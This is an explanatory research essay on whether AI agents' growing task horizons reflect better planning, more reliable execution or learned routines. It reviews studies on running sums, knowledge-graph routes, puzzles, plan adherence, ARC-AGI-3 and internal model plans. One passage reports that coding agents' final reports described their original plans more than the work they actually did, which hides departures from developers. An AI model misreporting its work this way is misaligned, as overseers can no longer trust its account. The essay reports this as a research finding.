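METR's data on GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at 2 hours 17 minutes, show most clearly that repeated runs of a task often give the same result. Among tasks lasting between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been an independent coin toss, GPT-5 would have succeeded in all six runs on about 1 task in 64, failed in all six on about 1 in 64, and had mixed results on about 97% of tasks.

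The actual pattern is close to what we would see if GPT-5 had a 93% chance of success on half the tasks and a 7% chance on the other half. Its overall success rate near the horizon would still be 50%, but 50% would poorly describe its chances on almost every task.

GPT-5 is not unusual in this. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, whereas METR's type of curve predicts about 60% if runs are independent. Different models also tend to succeed at the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73 in the data of Kwa and colleagues. Part of that correlation arises because short tasks are easier for all the models.

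Whatever makes an agent fail is often still there on the next attempt. In the online shop, an agent might fail all six attempts because it never thinks of giving each order a payment number, which would be a failure of means-end reasoning. It might instead have the idea every time but not know how to add the number to that particular database. It might lack a skill, such as reading logs from several machines together. Or the tests might be faulty and reject a correct repair. Any of these would produce six failures. Six successes are no easier to interpret, because the agent may have worked out a good plan each time or followed the same learned routine.

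Random slips could also produce some clustering if tasks that take people equally long require very different numbers of steps from an agent. An agent has an even chance of succeeding in all six runs of a task if its success rate is 89% per run, and an even chance of failing all six if the rate is 11%. If its accuracy per step is the same on both tasks, the second must have about 19 times as many steps as the first. A difference that large is conceivable, since agents write some programs in one go, while other jobs force them to run commands and wait for results. But it seems unlikely to explain two-thirds of the tasks near GPT-5's horizon.

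Changes between models are even harder to explain by a general fall in slips. Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was a little over twice that of Opus 4.5. If the newer model had only become less likely to fail in each minute's worth of work, by the same factor on every task, a 25% success rate should have risen to about 54%, and a 50% rate to about 73%. METR's set includes six public tasks that Opus 4.5 did not always complete. Opus 4.5 completed two of them 25% of the time, while Opus 4.6 completed them 100% and 86% of the time. On a third, the success rate rose from 50% to 100%. Opus 4.5 never completed the other three, and Opus 4.6 completed them 0%, 83% and 100% of the time. Even if Opus 4.5's true chance of completing the task that reached 100% had been 10%, the general improvement would have raised it only to about 36%.

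These six tasks, with only a few runs each, provide little data and are not typical of the whole set. Without the public tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 falls by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR notes that Opus 4.6 is particularly good at optimisation, which most of them involve. The pattern looks more like a model gaining skill at a particular kind of work than one making fewer mistakes everywhere. That skill could be a better way of choosing experiments, which would count as planning, or a set of standard tricks for making code run faster.

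One way to find out why an agent always fails a task is to give it a correct plan. The agent should then start to succeed if it lacked only the plan, but it will keep failing if it cannot carry out one of the steps.

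## Experiments that separate making a plan from carrying it out

Sinha and colleagues gave models a correct plan and measured how long they could carry it out. Each model got a dictionary pairing common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In every turn it received one or more of these words and had to look up their numbers, add them to a running total and report the result. If "apple" stands for 12 and "river" for −30, a model that receives "apple" and then "river" should report 12 and then −18. The dictionary stays in view and each turn supplies the next words for the same procedure, so the model needs neither outside knowledge nor planning, and any failure must be a failure of execution.

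### Long sums and spreading errors

In the simplest version, the models received one word per turn and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The team tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size). All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have had about a 50% chance of completing 69.

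Larger models lasted longer, even though some smaller ones did just as well on the first turn. This advantage could not have come from knowing more or finding better plans, the strengths people often credit to larger models.

The models also became less accurate as the sum went on. The growing length of the record and the mistakes in it were both possible causes, so the team separated them by rewriting the models' earlier answers. When every earlier answer was correct, any drop in accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100 had to come from length. The team then inserted wrong answers at increasing rates, and accuracy at turn 100 fell further each time. Errors in the record therefore led to more errors, an effect the team calls self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled a long, correct record almost perfectly, but wrong answers still made them less accurate. The team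 attributes this to training, which teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes probably continues with another mistake.

Models that reason before answering were largely unaffected by their own earlier errors. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when all their earlier answers were wrong.

The models seem to have ignored their earlier mistakes without noticing them, rather than recovering from them, because their written reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers. Hiding most of the old turns from models that don't reason also helped. Telling models to check their earlier totals worked less well. Gemma3 models improved at first but then ran out of space for text, while the reasoning Qwen3 models barely improved and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes during the check.

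Self-conditioning could make an agent more likely to fail as a task goes on. To see whether it happens outside arithmetic, the team went through failed runs that other researchers had annotated on three more realistic benchmarks. They judged that about 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures on the three benchmarks looked like self-conditioning. In one case, an agent shopping online kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These figures depend on how the team read the annotations. The failures they counted included illogical plans and wrong diagnoses as well as slips, so earlier errors may also damage planning in realistic tasks.

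### How far execution alone can go

The team also measured the most words a model could handle in a single turn and still get the total right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 handled at most six. These results date from September 2025, and the models are now several generations old.

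If step accuracy was constant, GPT-5's result implies about one error in 9,800 steps, and Claude 4 Sonnet's about one in 1,900. The measured task lengths are shorter than 50% horizons would be because they use an 80% threshold.

If a person needed ten seconds to look up and add each number, GPT-5's 2,176 words would take about six hours, and the person would never have to decide what to do next. Better execution alone can therefore let a model complete longer tasks.

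This does not show that better execution lengthened the tasks in METR's data. METR would not count the sum as a six-hour task, because several people could each add up part of the list. The order of the words makes no difference to the total, unlike the order of the changes in the online shop. Sinha and colleagues say that improvement on their task is necessary but not sufficient for carrying out long tasks in the real world.

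### When the difficulty is choosing ahead

An experiment can also remove the difficulties of execution, so that the agent only has to choose the steps. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with questions that an agent answers by following named links through a knowledge graph, a network of facts about people, places and things. To find which languages people speak in the home country of a film's director, for example, the agent should go from the film to the director, then to the country, then to its languages. The film also has a link called "language", which looks relevant but leads only to the language of the film.

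The team gave the agent a part of the graph that was certain to contain a route to the answer. Following a link always worked, so the agent could fail only by choosing badly or stopping too soon. The team kept the model the same and compared four ways of choosing:

- Single-step choice rates each available link and takes the best one.
- Beam search keeps the eight best partial routes, ranked by the total of their ratings so far.
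- Lookahead explores two steps ahead from each link before choosing.
- FLARE, the team's own planner, simulates many routes up to three steps long and rates each route as a whole. It uses these ratings to choose one link, follows it and then plans again.

The table gives averages over three sets of questions, and the accuracy figures are also averaged over four models and two scaffolds. A trap is a first link that rates highly but leads somewhere much worse than another available link does.

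| Way of choosing | Correct answers | Took a trap at the first step | Average step of first mistake | Reached the answer after a mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single step | 71.5% | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 74.7% | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Lookahead | 77.6% | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 83.2% | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

As the required route got longer, accuracy fell quickly with single-step choice and beam search, and more slowly with lookahead. The first choice mattered most. All the methods did equally well when the team forced them to start with a good link, and all failed when it forced them into a trap.

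The trap figures partly follow from how the team defined a trap. A link counts as a trap only if it rates near the top on the same score that single-step choice uses, so single-step choice was likely to take many traps. The accuracy figures, which don't have this problem, show a gain of about 6 percentage points from looking two steps ahead and about 12 from the full planner.

Better planning alone therefore produced more success on longer routes, since the model was the same and no action could fail. Longer time horizons could come from better planning as well as from the more reliable execution that Sinha and colleagues measured. But the routes were short. The team used two sets of questions to study route length, and even those in the harder set typically need only two to four links, which is much shorter than a software task lasting several hours.

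### Whether reasoning is a form of planning

Wang, Wu and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that step-by-step reasoning is not planning. Their proof uses a choice between two actions, A and B, where A has the higher rating but leads to nothing, while B leads to a reward on the next step. An agent that follows the ratings takes A and gets nothing, however large the reward for B. Keeping more routes doesn't solve the problem, because enough highly rated dead ends can push B off the list of routes the agent keeps. An agent that looks one step ahead finds the reward and chooses B.

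Looking further ahead has the same weakness on a larger scale, because a reward can always lie just out of sight. For a task of H steps and an agent that looks k steps ahead, the team proves that the worst-case loss is at least

R × ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋,

where R is the largest reward available in one step and the brackets mean rounding down. In a 13-step task, an agent that looks two steps ahead can miss four such rewards.

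The proof applies to any agent whose ratings leave out what happens later, but it doesn't establish that language models reason this way. A model might rate the "director" link highly because it has worked out that the director leads to a country and the country to its languages. Choosing the highest-rated link would then be planning, because the rating would already take later steps into account. The experiment shows that the models' ratings often didn't do this, but it tested Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o models from 2024.

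The team's results on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, suggest that training can provide much of the benefit of adding a planner. An agent that acted step by step completed 61.3% of the tasks, and adding the FLARE planner raised this to 77.8%. An agent trained with reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4% without a planner in its scaffold. Its training might have taught it to look ahead or given it good routines for household tasks, and the success rates don't distinguish between these explanations.

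### One failure, two readings

The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) shows how hard it can be to tell bad planning from bad execution. In that paper, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle that can be made larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves. On each kind of puzzle, the models did well up to a certain size and then failed completely. Near that size, they also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. The Apple team concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve problems.

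Sinha and colleagues attribute the failures to slips in execution, since the models started out on the correct plan. Arithmetic supports this reading. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right and never repairs a mistake will solve the puzzle 88% of the time with seven disks, 36% with ten and only 2% with twelve, even though its plan and its accuracy on each move stay the same.

The Apple team had put a step-by-step method for the Tower of Hanoi in the instructions, and the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. The team found this surprising, since following a method should be easier than finding one, and took it as further evidence of weak reasoning. But we would also expect this result if the models already knew the method. The result is evidence against the models' ability to carry out a long procedure, but it is not much evidence about their ability to devise one.

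In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Alex Lawsen objected that some of the test's larger puzzles required more text than the models could produce, and that some had no solution. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves for the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, models wrote one that worked. This is good evidence that they had a correct method, but it doesn't show that they worked it out themselves, because the puzzle is a standard exercise in programming textbooks.

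The Apple team's best evidence comes from River Crossing, a puzzle in which a small boat has to carry people across a river without leaving certain people together. One Claude model could make around 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, but went wrong after about four in a River Crossing puzzle that takes only 11. A model that got 99% of moves right would finish 11 moves about 90% of the time. Slips can explain the failure only if they are much more common in River Crossing, which is possible because each move requires checking who is left with whom. The model may also have failed to look ahead. The Apple team suggested that the model had seen few examples of River Crossing in training. If so, its success on the Tower of Hanoi may have come more from a learned routine than from planning.

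So the Tower of Hanoi results are weak evidence against planning, and the River Crossing result is somewhat stronger evidence. Neither puzzle is enough to conclude whether reasoning models can plan in general.

### Whether agents keep to their own plans

In ordinary work, an agent has to make its own plan, and it may not follow even a good one. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* with three models on ALFWorld, two sets of website tasks and SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real software. The model wrote a plan, then worked in an ordinary action loop with the plan in view. A program later matched the planned steps to the agent's actions. A run counted as following the plan only if every step the program could check appeared in the planned order, though extra actions in between were allowed.

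The team reports that on ALFWorld, SWE-bench and one set of website tasks, only 22 to 45% of runs kept to their plans, although its detailed results include a lower figure of 12% for one model on SWE-bench. On the other set of website tasks, 42 to 68% of runs kept to their plans.

Agents kept longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, they kept 37 to 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5 to 21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. Some decline is expected, because a plan counts as kept only if no step is missing. If an agent kept each step with a probability of 85%, it would keep 44% of five-step plans and 20% of ten-step plans, which is a smaller drop than the one on ALFWorld.

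An agent can be right to break its plan. Suppose the agent in the online shop plans its three changes and then discovers that the database already has a suitable place for the payment number. It should skip the first change, but the program would record a broken plan, just as it would if the agent had forgotten the third change.

The study's plan categories make this problem worse. The models could choose between four types of plan, and one of them, the sequential plan, lets the agent revise the remaining steps after each result. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 chose a sequential plan for at least 107 of the 134 tasks in every run. But the program compared its actions with the original steps, so an agent could be counted as breaking its plan when it made a revision that the plan allowed.

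People also found it hard to judge whether an agent had followed its plan. Two annotators who read the same 100 ALFWorld runs agreed on 71% of them, but their kappa was only 0.35, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The program agreed with each annotator about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

The study gives better evidence on whether agents should stick to their plans, because the team also built scaffolds that control how an agent uses its plan. One makes the agent follow a fixed plan to the end, and another makes it reconsider the remaining steps after each result. The table compares success rates under these scaffolds with those of agents that could see a plan but were free to ignore it.

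| Benchmark and model | Free to ignore the plan | Fixed plan | Plan revised after each step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.6 | 54% | 55% | 66% |
| ALFWorld, Gemma 4 | 15% | 52% | 55% |
| SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4 | 36% | 37% | 40% |
| SWE-bench, Qwen3.6 | 22% | 30% | 24% |
| SWE-bench, Gemma 4 | 13% | 25% | 17% |

Agents did at least slightly better with a fixed plan than when they could ignore it, which suggests that some of their departures from the plan were mistakes. Revising the plan worked better still on ALFWorld, where an agent often doesn't know where an object is until it looks. On SWE-bench, two of the three models did worse with revision than with a fixed plan. The scaffolds also differ in other ways, such as how often they call the model, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of following the plan.

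The highest success rates came from other scaffolds. DeepSeek-V4 reached 92% on ALFWorld with a scaffold that carries out several competing plans and picks the best result. Extra attempts explain only part of this, because three ordinary attempts with the same selection method reached 53%.

Reminding agents of their plan is another way to tell forgetting from sensible replanning. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs in which agents repaired software under different instructions. The standard plan was to find the faulty code, reproduce the bug, fix it and test the fix. Repeating this plan every five steps reduced departures from it and raised the success rate. Reminders should not have helped if the agents left the plan only for good reasons, so in at least some cases they probably failed to maintain a subgoal. But agents given a poor plan did worse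 than agents given none, evidently because they followed some bad instructions that they should have dropped.

The researchers supplied these plans. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) studied plans that agents wrote themselves, in a collection of 5,851 coding sessions by real developers. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its final report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work it did. A developer who reads only the report could therefore miss a departure, whether it was a lapse or a sensible change.

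It is also unclear which plan an agent should follow. In 535 of these sessions, the agent made both a formal task list and plans in ordinary prose, and the two matched poorly. The lists usually came early and followed the developer's request. The prose plans came after the agent had read some code, and they covered only the next few steps, so an agent that drops an item from its list may be following a newer and better plan.

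A low rate of following plans is therefore good evidence that a written plan doesn't reliably predict what an agent will do, but weak evidence that the agent can't plan. Judging a particular departure requires knowing what the agent had learned just before it. Skipping a step after an unexpected result may be good planning, while skipping it when nothing has changed is more likely to be a lapse.

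### What artificial tasks leave out

The running sum and the knowledge graph are fully visible from the start, but most engineering problems aren't. The agent in the online shop can't know that slow replies cause the double payments until it has read the logs. Acting gives it the information it needs to plan, so a mistake in execution, such as searching the wrong log, can lead to a bad plan.

The sum also has only one correct procedure. Sinha and colleagues point out that a realistic task may have several, so an agent could depart from the plan it was given and still be right. The choice of plan affects how many steps the agent must take and how hard they are. The plan to use payment numbers required three changes at the shop. A plan to stop every repeat request might have required dozens, and it would have failed however well it was carried out, because network delays are unpredictable.

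Artificial tasks often leave out feedback as well. In the sum task, the model isn't told when a total is wrong, and the main score counts a run as failed after one mistake, even if the model later corrects it. In software, an agent gets error messages and test results and can often undo a change. This feedback matters because, according to the survey by Chen and colleagues, models do not reliably improve their reasoning by checking it without outside evidence. Results on the sum task may therefore understate how far an agent can get in real work by recovering from its errors.

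In realistic tasks, it is also hard to give an agent a plan without giving it knowledge. An agent that fails in the online shop might succeed once someone tells it to use payment numbers. It may have failed earlier because it could not work back from the goal to that solution, or because it did not know that a payment machine can reject repeats.

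## Tests for learned routine: unfamiliar problems and evidence inside the model

Another way to test whether an agent is planning is to change the problem so that its usual routine stops working. An agent that plans should cope with unfamiliar surface features and drop a step that no longer serves the goal, whereas a learned routine should fail to start without its usual cues and continue even when its result is not wanted anymore.

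Suppose the agent in the online shop has just made a place in the database for payment numbers. It then reads a message saying that the shop switched that morning to a payment company that already rejects repeat requests. The other two changes are now unnecessary. An agent that chose them to ensure that "nobody pays twice" should stop, or at least ask, whereas one following a standard recipe for double payments would probably finish them. The message should state the fact without telling the agent to stop, because obeying an instruction to stop could also be a routine.

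### What rats and ravens do

Psychologists have long used this kind of test, called outcome devaluation, on animals. In *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind free. They then made some rats ill after they ate the earned food, and others ill after they ate the free food. When the rats were given the lever again, those that had learned to avoid the earned food pressed less than the others. The lever delivered nothing during this test, so the rats could not have learned from it that pressing now led to something unpleasant. They had to combine two things they had learned separately, that the lever produced this food and that this food was bad.

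Adams found in 1982 that the effect of devaluing the food depends on the amount of training. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed the lever less after the food lost its appeal, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing. Before the devaluation, an observer could not have told the goal-directed rats from the habitual ones.

The dispute over whether ravens plan shows how hard it is to identify planning from success alone. In *Ravens Parallel Great Apes in Flexible Planning for Tool-Use and Bartering*, Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) taught five ravens to open a box of food with a stone tool. Later, with the box gone, the ravens could choose one object from a tray. They usually took the tool, even when the box did not return for 17 hours. Kabadayi and Osvath concluded that ravens plan for future events.

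Lind (2018), in *What Can Associative Learning Do for Planning?*, reproduced the ravens' pattern of choices with a simulated animal that had no representation of the future. The simulated animal took the tool because it had led to food so often during training that it had become attractive in itself. The ravens' choices fit both this explanation and planning. A devaluation test could help distinguish the two, for example by letting a raven see that the box is now empty before it chooses. A raven that wants the tool only to get food from the box should then lose interest in the tool.

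The same difficulty is greater with AI models, because they are trained on an enormous amount of public text and code. To rule out a learned routine, a researcher has to find a problem for which the training data contains no ready-made answer.

### Planning puzzles in disguise

One way to test for learned routine is to keep a puzzle's structure and replace its words. Blocksworld, a standard puzzle in planning research, asks for a sequence of moves that turns one arrangement of blocks into another. A hand can hold one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues, 2023) is a set of such puzzles that includes a disguised version called Mystery Blocksworld, in which "pick up" becomes "attack", "put down" becomes "succumb", and one block "craves" another instead of sitting on it. The rules are unchanged, so the same plans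 work. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026), which uses PlanBench to test a training method, describes the disguise as a test of whether a model recovers the underlying structure without help from the vocabulary.

In early tests, GPT-4 solved about a third of the plain Blocksworld puzzles and almost none of the disguised ones, although the two versions are equally easy for a conventional planning program. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved about 98% of the plain puzzles and 53% of the disguised ones.

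The best recent models solve nearly all of PlanBench. According to *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% on four sets of puzzles, including Mystery Blocksworld and a disguised delivery puzzle. Adding a system that translates the puzzles into a formal planning language changed its average by only 0.1%. Other models were less consistent; GPT-5-mini averaged 77% without that system, and its results varied widely between sets.

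PlanBench's Blocksworld puzzles have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) therefore made harder ones, with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains (kinds of puzzle), based on an international competition for planning programs. Each task had a disguised version, in which random strings of characters replaced every name. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan.

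| Model | Plain tasks solved | Disguised tasks solved | Disguised as a share of plain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 88% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 87% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 94% |

The best conventional planner in the comparison solved 234 tasks, with a limit of 30 minutes per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat it on the plain tasks and nearly matched it on the disguised ones. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested.

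GPT-5 solved more disguised tasks than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the number it solved fell by a larger proportion when the names changed. So a model that is better at solving planning puzzles doesn't always rely less on familiar words. Small differences in the table may be noise, since Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more tasks in the Transport domain with disguised names than with plain ones.

A low score on disguised puzzles is weaker evidence against planning than it looks. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gradually replaced the names in Blocksworld while leaving the possible moves unchanged. As the share of replaced names rose from none to all, a language model's success fell from 67.5% to 40%. The extra failures came from malformed actions and from actions that were impossible at that point. The model may not have been planning, or it may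 have had a sensible plan but failed to execute it because it lost track of which strange word stood for which action. Disguise makes puzzles more laborious even for models that solve them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, wrote much more reasoning on the disguised tasks than on the plain ones.

Success on disguised puzzles is better evidence of planning because it rules out routines that depend on particular words, but a model could still be using a routine that depends on the puzzle's structure. When Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning, they found that it consistently recognised four of the eight disguised domains. One was Sokoban, a game in which a player pushes boxes around a grid, which the model identified from the grid and the pushing alone. Once a model recognises a puzzle, it could apply a method it already knows.

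However, recognition does not seem to account for most of the success. When the names changed, the number of tasks Gemini 3.1 Pro solved fell from 104 to 97 in the four domains it recognised, and from 141 to 134 in the four it never recognised. If it had depended on recalling known puzzles, we would expect a much larger loss in the domains it did not recognise.

The model's approach to Blocksworld looks more like a routine. It often put every block on the table and then built the required towers from scratch. This always works, and the unstacking is the same for every goal. If the goal requires moving only the top block of a tall tower, an agent that works back from the goal would move only that block. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, so the wasted moves did not lower the model's scores.

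### Games with unstated rules

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, gives the player no rules or stated goal, whereas a disguised puzzle still comes with a full list of rules and a goal. It consists of 135 hand-made games on a grid, each with a series of levels that add new complications. The player has to try the available actions, work out what they do, guess what counts as winning and then win.

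The scoring rewards efficiency by comparing the number of actions an agent takes with the number taken by the second-best of ten people playing for the first time, The Decoder reported at the launch. The ratio is squared, so an agent that needs twice as many actions gets about a quarter of the credit, and one that needs ten times as many gets about 1%. An agent that finds the answer by trying everything will score close to zero.

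Every leading model scored below 1% at the launch. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25%, despite its time horizon of about 12 hours. It could complete software tasks that take a person most of a day, but was almost unable to play a small unfamiliar game efficiently. This is some of the clearest evidence that a model can have a long time horizon without a general ability to plan.

The models also failed in ways we would expect from learned routines. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded games and the models' reasoning from May 2026. The models often mistook a new game for a familiar one, such as Tetris or Frogger, and wasted actions testing the familiar game's rules. In one game, GPT-5.5 needed to combine keys but acted as if it were playing Breakout.

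Claude Opus 4.7 won the first level of another game in 37 actions, even though it wrongly treated clicking, the game's main action, as a way to teleport its character. The level was easy enough that this mistake didn't matter. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on targets and never recovered. A benchmark with only the first level would have counted this as a success. ARC Prize first reviewed the recordings with AI coding tools and then checked the findings by hand, so these cases are more useful as examples than as a measure of how common each failure was.

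Scores have risen quickly since then. The table combines the launch results with later figures from ARC Prize and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The standard scaffold carries forward only the notes the model selects. The scaffolds used for the highest scores can also keep the model's earlier reasoning from one move to the next and shorten the record when it gets too long.

| Model | Released or tested (2026) | Standard scaffold | Highest listed score |
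| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.25% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

News reports often compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but the two scores come from different scaffolds. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a large improvement in two months.

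The scaffold's effect suggests that much of the earlier failure came from a lack of memory. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that retaining GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and condensing long records tripled its score. The model solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first under the standard scaffold. An agent that loses its theory of the game after every move has to rebuild it each time and can hardly maintain a subgoal. This weakens the evidence from Opus 4.6's poor score, because some of its trouble may have come from forgetting what it had worked out. METR's scaffold would not have caused as much forgetting.

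The current scores are fairly strong evidence against the view that agents have only become more reliable at executing familiar sequences. Nobody gives the agent a plan or even a goal, so better execution alone could not have produced these scores. Efficient play is further evidence. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The model's notes described each game as a set of compact logical rules, in a shorthand it had devised for tracking the game's state and planning its actions. Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, calls this an impressive result in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* but says that nobody knows how robust the ability is.

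One reason for caution is that this kind of game is less unfamiliar than it was in March. ARC Prize keeps the games used for scoring separate from the public ones, so a model can't score well just by memorising winning moves from the public set. But developers can train models on the public games or on imitations of them. A model could then learn a good general procedure, such as trying each action once, recording what changed and looking for something to match. That procedure would include planning if the agent used its notes to work out a route to the goal, but it might fail in a setting that doesn't look like a grid game.

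The score also combines several abilities, which ARC Prize lists as exploration, building a model of the game, setting goals, and planning and execution. If a game's rules are hard to discover but winning takes few moves, higher scores mainly reflect skill at discovering the rules. To isolate planning, researchers could give an agent the rules of an unfamiliar game and vary only how far ahead it has to look.

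### Code that no model had seen

Puzzles and games are very different from the tasks METR uses to measure time horizons. Kwa and colleagues checked more directly whether agents depend on remembered solutions in software work, by asking them to make a small set of changes to METR's own unpublished code, which the models could not have seen in training.

The result depends on whose working time counts as the task length. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Agents did worse than the maintainers' times would predict, but about as well as the contractors' times would predict.

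A repair might take a maintainer 10 minutes and a skilled contractor new to the project 100. Under METR's formula, with β = 0.86, an agent with a one-hour horizon should complete 82% of 10-minute tasks but only 39% of 100-minute tasks. A success rate of about 40% on such repairs would be poor if judged by the maintainer's time but normal if judged by the contractor's. The contractor's time is the better comparison, because METR's main task times also come mostly from newcomers.

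If agents had achieved their time horizons largely by remembering published answers, they should have done worse on the unpublished code than even the contractors' times predicted. They didn't, which is evidence against memorised answers being the main source of their success. But the set was small, so the test could have missed a moderate effect. The agents also used models from early 2025 or before, and later models could differ in how much they rely on remembered solutions.

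The experiment provides little evidence about learned routines in the wider sense. METR's code was private, but its bugs were presumably common kinds. A model trained on thousands of public repairs for missing-file errors can fix another without remembering that exact case or working back from a goal. To test for this, METR would need unpublished bugs for which the usual repair makes things worse.

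### Plans inside the model

All these tests infer planning from behaviour. Researchers can also look for a plan inside the model, in its activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it processes its input. A probe, a simple program trained to read information from the activations, may reveal what the model is going to do later. But the information could be present without having any effect, so researchers also have to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes to match. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes representations that are compatible with planning from sites in the model that cause the later output.

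The best-known evidence of planning inside a language model comes from rhyme. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The team found activations representing "rabbit" at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. This suggests that the model, although it writes from left to right, represented a possible rhyme in advance rather than finding one only when it reached the last word.

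When they then intervened to suppress "rabbit", the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", which doesn't rhyme, it wrote a line that led sensibly to "green". The experiment resembles outcome devaluation, because changing the end also changed the means. A model that was only continuing familiar phrases should have begun the same line and had trouble fitting the last word. The result is strong evidence of means-end reasoning on a very small scale, where the end is a word and the means are the six or so words before it.

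Sokoban provides evidence of planning over more steps. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game through rewards, with no planning method built in. Using probes, they found that its activations represented the directions in which it would later move and push boxes across particular squares. These directions formed routes, which the network extended and changed as it computed, dropping those that turned out not to work. When the researchers altered the activations to represent a longer route in place of a shorter one, the network usually took the longer route.

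The Sokoban network also played better when it had extra time to compute before its first move, as we would expect if it used the time to improve a plan. Its training rewarded only results, as some of the training behind recent AI agents does. Such training can therefore produce real planning, though the network learned to plan in only one game, after practising on a huge number of levels.

Chess networks also look several moves ahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a network that chose moves without a separate search program. They replaced the activations for particular squares with activations from a slightly different position. Changing the activations for the square where a piece would land two turns later disrupted the network's choice of its current move unusually strongly. Cruz (2025) extended this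 kind of test in *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* and found that the network processed information about positions up to seven moves ahead.

Evidence of longer plans in language models is less direct. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) estimates how far ahead a model plans by measuring how much its internal states early in a text reveal about those later on (their mutual information). Planning would produce a strong connection, but so would a topic that stays the same throughout. *ParaScopes* (2025) tries to decode information about future text from a model's activations, and notes that existing tools for altering activations were not designed for longer-term plans.

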